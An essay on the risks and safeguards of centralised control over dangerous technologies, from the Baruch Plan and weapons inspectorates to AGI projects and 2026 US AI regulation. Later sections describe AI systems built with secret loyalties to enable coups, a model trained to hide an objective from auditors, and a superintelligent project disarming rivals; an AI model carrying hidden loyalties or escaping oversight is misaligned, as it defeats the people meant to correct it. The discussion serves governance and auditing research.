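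Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan had more than enough reasons to fail. Stalin was committed to building his own bomb. Many American officials wanted bombs to deter the larger Soviet army, and expected their monopoly to last for years. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have revealed targets to American bombers, a problem that better diplomacy could not have solved. Still, they find it amazing that the talks got as far as they did, and conclude that radical schemes can win wide support in a crisis and lose it quickly. They caution that this is a single case and that the evidence from the Soviet side is much thinner.

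Some people then wanted to impose international control of atomic energy by force. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot urged the United States to bomb Soviet atomic plants unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. Several generals favoured preventive war, and even the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to threaten it. Two things weighed against preventive war: the public was tired of fighting, and the United States had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947. Still, anyone proposing to bind unwilling states has to count the risk of war among the costs.

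### Inspectors without an army

The two main inspection bodies that governments did create are far weaker than Baruch's authority.

| | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) |
|---|---|---|
| Began work | 1957 | 1997 |
| Yearly cost | a little over €150 million for inspections | roughly €80 million in total |
| Routine work | accounts for nuclear material in about 190 countries | verified the destruction of 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons; inspects chemical factories |
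| Strongest power | special inspection of undeclared sites | surprise inspection of any site at a member's request |
| Use of that power | North Korea refused one in 1993 | no member has ever requested one |

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) have both missed serious violations. Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly checked declared material at Iraq's Tuwaitha complex while Iraqi scientists worked on a secret weapons programme in other buildings there. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had kept using sarin and chlorine. Neither body can punish violators. They report violations to governments, which often disagree about what to do.

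The IAEA has mostly not gained powers beyond its mandate. When it wanted access to more sites after its failure in Iraq, it drew up an additional agreement that each country could accept or refuse. More than 140 have accepted. Iran stopped applying the agreement in 2021, and suspended cooperation with the agency after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in 2025.

The OPCW is a less clear case. In 2018 its members voted by 82 to 24 to let it name those responsible for chemical attacks, as well as establish whether attacks had happened. Russia said this went beyond the convention, which can't be amended if any member votes against the change. Supporters said the convention already allowed it. The new power was modest and probably useful, but the 82 countries were fewer than half of the members, so a central body can gain powers without most of its members voting for them.

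The OPCW has also yielded to pressure from a powerful state. In 2002 the United States led a campaign to remove the organisation's first director-general, José Bustani, who was trying to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention while Washington prepared for war. Members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international labour tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful, but he did not get his job back.

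Neither the IAEA nor the OPCW has become tyrannical in a combined 98 years of work, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. If such bodies each had a 3% chance of turning tyrannical every year, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no case in 98 years, and a 78% chance that any one body would turn tyrannical within 50 years. The two bodies also have no police or weapons, so their record tells us little about how an authority with both would behave.

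### How central control goes wrong

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates, or some other narrow group. It can begin before the agency exists, as when Bernard Baruch's plan for international atomic control reserved most uranium mining for private firms. An agency can also come to serve a single country. The Soviet physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn expected any international atomic authority to be American in practice. In the 1990s the UN Security Council gave weapons inspectors sweeping access to Iraq, and American newspapers later reported that United States intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's government.

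A central authority also removes competition between states. When the king of Portugal turned Columbus down, Columbus found money in Spain. In China, one imperial court could end the ocean voyages of the fifteenth century, and a Chinese admiral had no rival court to ask. If a world authority wrongly banned a line of research, scientists would likewise have no other government to turn to.

Central planners can make technical mistakes too, and secrecy leaves fewer people able to correct them. The 1946 plan would have supplied power stations with "denatured" fuel that could not be used in bombs. The experts believed such fuel was possible, but it is not. If the authority had been created, it would have shipped bomb material around the world in the belief that it was safe.

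Having many independent regulators is safer only for some dangers. Suppose ten countries each have a regulator with a 10% chance of wrongly approving something disastrous, and their mistakes are independent. If the harm stays local, the chance that all ten countries suffer is one in ten billion, and the cautious ones serve as a warning to the rest. The harm from thalidomide stayed largely local in this way, as West Germany allowed the drug and the United States kept it off the market. If one approval anywhere can destroy the world, the chance of disaster is 65%, compared with 10% under a single regulator. The case for centralising is therefore strong only for dangers that cross borders before anyone can react.

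The people who guard a technology may use it themselves. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, posted the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001, though a later scientific review found the genetic evidence less conclusive than the FBI had suggested. The staff of a world authority might control something much more powerful than a few grams of spores, which would not be enough for one man to take over a country.

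### Coups with fewer accomplices

Dictators need many people to obey them. In August 1991, an attempt by Soviet hardliners to seize power in Moscow collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the parliament building.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, argue that leaders might stop depending on people who can refuse their orders. If AI systems replaced soldiers and officials, a leader could make the systems loyal to himself. Developers could build in secret loyalties, so that systems that seemed to serve the public would side with one person in a crisis. A small group could also keep the most capable systems for itself and use them to plan a coup, design weapons or break into computers. Davidson and colleagues recommend training AI systems to refuse to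 help with coups, checking them for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the most capable ones.

The argument that AI could enable a coup depends on AI being reliable enough to replace the people whose refusal could stop one, and on the coup's leaders being able to control it. Armies do not yet rely on AI in this way, but they may do so before anyone has tested the safeguards. A president or a company director could attempt such a coup even without a world authority, but centralising AI would increase the danger by leaving fewer rivals able to notice or resist.

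### One AI project or several?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines this trade-off for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Some people want to merge the leading Western companies' efforts into one project, so that nobody has to cut corners to beat a domestic rival. A single project would also have fewer security systems for spies to attack, and would get better government help protecting them. Pooling the companies' computing power might lengthen the American lead over China, which would leave more time to pause when the systems became dangerous.

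Each of these benefits could be small or even negative. China might respond by merging its own projects and trying harder to steal the results. A single project might be slower and more bureaucratic, and leaders who had created it to beat China would find it politically harder to pause. Competition also improves safety in some ways, because companies scrutinise each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. Governments could also regulate several companies without merging them.

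Forethought's main worry is concentrated power. When several AI companies compete, each has to sell its best systems to keep up, so the rest of the world gets access to them. A single project could keep its best systems for itself. It would also work more closely with the government, and fewer outside experts could detect a secret loyalty in its systems. Its founders could require it to let many firms adapt and sell its models, but that would only be a policy, which a project with enough power could ignore. Forethought's best guess is that centralising is probably harmful overall, though it considers the question very uncertain and describes the work as a rough research note.

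The argument is persuasive about power but less so about accidents. If any project could build a system that escapes human control, each extra project adds to the risk of disaster. Forethought expects regulation to limit this risk, but regulating all the companies strictly enough to do so would itself be a form of central control.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* is more favourable to a monopoly, as long as several countries share it. It suggests that most of the benefit would come from giving one international project sole control of AGI development while making it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. The two positions are compatible, because each government in a shared monopoly could resist the others. A shared monopoly would also be much harder to negotiate than a national one.

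Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, compare a central international body for AI with a patchwork of separate agreements. A central body would have more political weight and avoid duplicated work, but it might be slow to adapt and hard to fix if it was badly designed. As with other treaties, strict rules deter countries from joining, while rules that everyone will accept tend to be weak. They think a well-designed central body could work for a set of closely related issues, and that someone should keep checking whether a patchwork is organising itself or is inadequate.

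### The American dispute of 2026

The United States government used emergency power over AI before Congress had agreed on a procedure for using it. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models. According to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), a partisan source, the company said it had about 90 minutes' warning and no detailed explanation. Anthropic could not check its users' citizenship, so it cut off everyone.

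Congress is now considering giving the government more formal powers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who would test models | What else it would do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | independent organisations | sets no binding federal safety standards |
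| MONITOR Act | independent organisations | requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | government evaluators inside companies | sets safety standards, allows limits on how fast capabilities grow, and makes developers liable for unintended harm to others |

The strongest power in the SAFE AI Act, which lets the commerce secretary issue emergency orders to halt development, would be available almost immediately, but most of the act would take effect only after 18 months. *Reining in AI is a world-wide effort* (Kyler, 2026) describes a separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, that would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow down or shut down models that threaten catastrophic harm. Senators from both parties are also negotiating a law that would let companies go to federal court to challenge a decision to block a model.

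David Sacks, who was the White House's AI czar until March and still advises President Trump, predicts that such laws will lead to "a surveillance and censorship state". He imagines officials refusing to approve models until companies remove opinions the government dislikes. Officials could use a power to approve models that way. But the June order suggests that the government can already take a model offline with little notice. A law that required published reasons and allowed an appeal would restrain the government more than no law would.

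Sacks also accuses Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of seeking regulatory capture. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces a post from September in which he told Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead" and slow down by themselves, since they already lead the industry. He suspected them of wanting to form a cartel, to replace liability for harm with official approval, and to have friendly evaluators police their competitors. He singled out METR, an evaluation group he called "intertwined" with Anthropic's investors and staff. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) reports that in August he compared the proposed regulator to the queue at a driving-licence office and warned that the delays would let China win.

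The usual reply is that a company that slows down alone improves safety only until a rival catches up, which is why Amodei wants a law that covers everyone. Anthropic has also partly taken Sacks's advice by delaying its next model. Amodei's November plan would let the government stop Anthropic from training a model or using it internally. It would be odd for a company to request this if it expected to control the regulator.

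That doesn't refute the charge, because a large company can accept a heavy burden if it ruins smaller rivals. Supporters of regulation share some of the suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. The SAFE AI Act would address two of Sacks's complaints by using government evaluators and keeping companies liable.

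The dispute over evaluators matters because they are supposed to be the outside check. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. The company can require narrow redactions to their reports but can't veto them. In a review published the same month, METR called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", although it agreed that the current risk was probably low. The review shows that METR has some independence, but METR still depends on Anthropic for its access, and one critical report isn't enough to tell what METR would do if a finding threatened the company's survival.

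The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says an agency's power to block models is limited by its ability to test every release. It suggests that, with only about five leading companies, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. But the government would still have to hire people who could earn far more at the companies they tested.

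Most oversight is currently voluntary. In September, the heads of six large technology companies signed an accord with Trump that relies mainly on internal and external auditors, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The White House has since set a 31 December deadline for leading developers to hire outside auditors.

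### Safeguards that have worked, and where

Auditors are more honest when the companies they check don't choose or pay them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment with the pollution regulator in several hundred factories. Normally each factory hired its own auditor, and the auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. For a random half of the factories, the regulator assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. Governments could copy this design for AI companies or biology laboratories at little cost.

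Narrow mandates, expiry dates and courts have a mixed record of limiting central power. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress let American investigators demand business records relevant to terrorism. The National Security Agency used this power to collect the phone records of millions of ordinary people. A secret court repeatedly approved the programme, and Congress extended the law each time it was about to expire. The safeguards began to work only after Edward Snowden made the programme public in 2013. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law did not authorise the collection, and Congress ended the programme that year. The law expired in 2020.

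Keeping the public informed is a serious problem for strict regulation of dangerous technology, because some of the reasons for a ban may be too dangerous to publish. An authority could publish the number of its inspections, refusals and arrests without revealing how to make a weapon. It could also show the secret evidence to judges or legislators from several countries. But officials would still decide what was too dangerous to reveal, and they would be tempted to keep their own mistakes secret too.

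Expiry dates work best when somebody powerful wants the arrangement to change. Britain passed a temporary anti-terrorism law in 1974, kept renewing it for a quarter of a century and then replaced it with a permanent one. But the countries that founded Intelsat, an international satellite organisation, in 1964 agreed to renegotiate its interim rules within a few years. The United States began with about 61% of the votes, and the permanent agreement capped any member's share at 40%. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) uses Intelsat as a model for an international AI project. However, Intelsat's other members had bargaining power because they could have built their own satellites, and countries dealing with a project that already had superintelligence might have none.

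Bostrom and Buterin both suggest systems that run only if several parties agree. The internet's central address book already works this way. Since 2010, several trusted people from an international group have had to meet in person with their keys before anyone can use the master code that protects it, and there has been no known abuse of the arrangement.

Requiring more key-holders to agree makes abuse less likely but paralysis more likely. Suppose three key-holders each have an independent 10% chance of being corrupt. If all three must agree, there is a 0.1% chance that they can abuse the system, but a 27% chance that at least one corrupt holder can paralyse it. If any two are enough, both chances are 2.8%. These figures would not hold if one government could threaten or appoint all three holders, because their chances of being corrupt would no longer be independent. Baruch and the Soviet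 Union argued over the same trade-off between abuse and paralysis in their dispute about the veto.

Courts can restrain even a global body if they are independent of it. In 2001 the UN Security Council put a Saudi businessman, Yassin Kadi, on a list of suspected supporters of terrorism, and countries froze his assets without giving him a chance to see the evidence. The European Union's highest court ruled in 2008 that the EU could not enforce the sanctions without giving him that chance. The next year the Security Council created an independent office to review requests for removal from the list, and the Council removed Kadi in 2012, eleven years after listing him. He could win only because Europe had courts that did not answer to the Security Council. A world authority that could override every court would remove this protection.

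The right to leave is the most reliable check on a government that its members dislike, as Britain showed when it left the European Union in 2020. It is also the hardest check to combine with strict global regulation, because a country that leaves can ignore the rules. North Korea used its right to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty and then tested a nuclear bomb. A compromise would let countries withdraw their money, staff and votes from a central body but not restart work that it had banned. They could then weaken an abusive authority without building banned weapons, though a tyrannical authority would be unlikely to respect this right.

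### Does leaving a technology alone spread power?

Even without regulation, power can end up in very few hands. After attempts to put nuclear weapons under international control failed, the United States kept a monopoly until 1949, and two superpowers then built nearly all the world's warheads. No global tyranny followed, partly because the Soviet Union was able to build a bomb quickly. A technology that let its first owner stop everyone else from catching up would remove that check.

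Forethought argues that AGI might be such a technology. If the first successful project quickly improved its systems into superintelligence, it might gain enough power to disarm other countries and block their research, and become a world government that nobody had chosen. A company's system might obey its chief executive, or shareholders who represent a small part of society, so Forethought prefers a project led by a coalition of democratic governments. It also says that a private company is the least likely kind of developer to rule the world, because its own government has an army and could take it over. The more realistic danger may be that a national leader seizes the company's systems once they are built.

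In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) suggest that if competition threatens to destroy the world, it could be beneficial to let one actor get far enough ahead to stabilise it. That would solve the problem of rival developers, but everyone else would have to trust that actor and would have no way to correct it.

These arguments weaken the assumption that doing nothing is the safe choice for liberty, but how much depends on how fast others can copy the leader. Chinese AI companies have stayed within about seven months of American ones, which suggests that, unless progress suddenly accelerated, several countries would have powerful systems at nearly the same time. In that case, a law that limits each company and keeps several in business would protect liberty better than either a world monopoly or no rules. If the leader could pull away within a few months,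 some form of shared control would have to be in place first, while governments still had roughly equal power.

### Evidence that would help

Historians could list all international bodies and emergency agencies with power to inspect, forbid or punish, and record how often each exceeded its mandate, how long this went unnoticed and what reversed it. They would need to include failed and forgotten bodies, since a list of famous ones would overrepresent both successes and scandals. Such a record could show whether expiry dates and outside courts make a measurable difference, but not how likely a world government is to become a tyranny.

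Experiments can test some safeguards. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to identify it. Three teams that could study the model's inner workings and training data succeeded, while a fourth that could only use the model as a customer failed. Governments could repeat the experiment with models whose developers had given them secret loyalties and tried hard to hide them. If inspectors regularly failed even with full access, a single AI project would be too dangerous to trust, whatever its charter required.

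Regulators could also assign evaluators to AI companies at random, as the Gujarat experiment did with factories, and plant known faults to see which evaluators report them. An authority with divided keys could hold unannounced drills in which its own leaders give an unlawful order. The number of key-holders who refused would be better evidence of whether the authority's limits hold than the text of its founding treaty.
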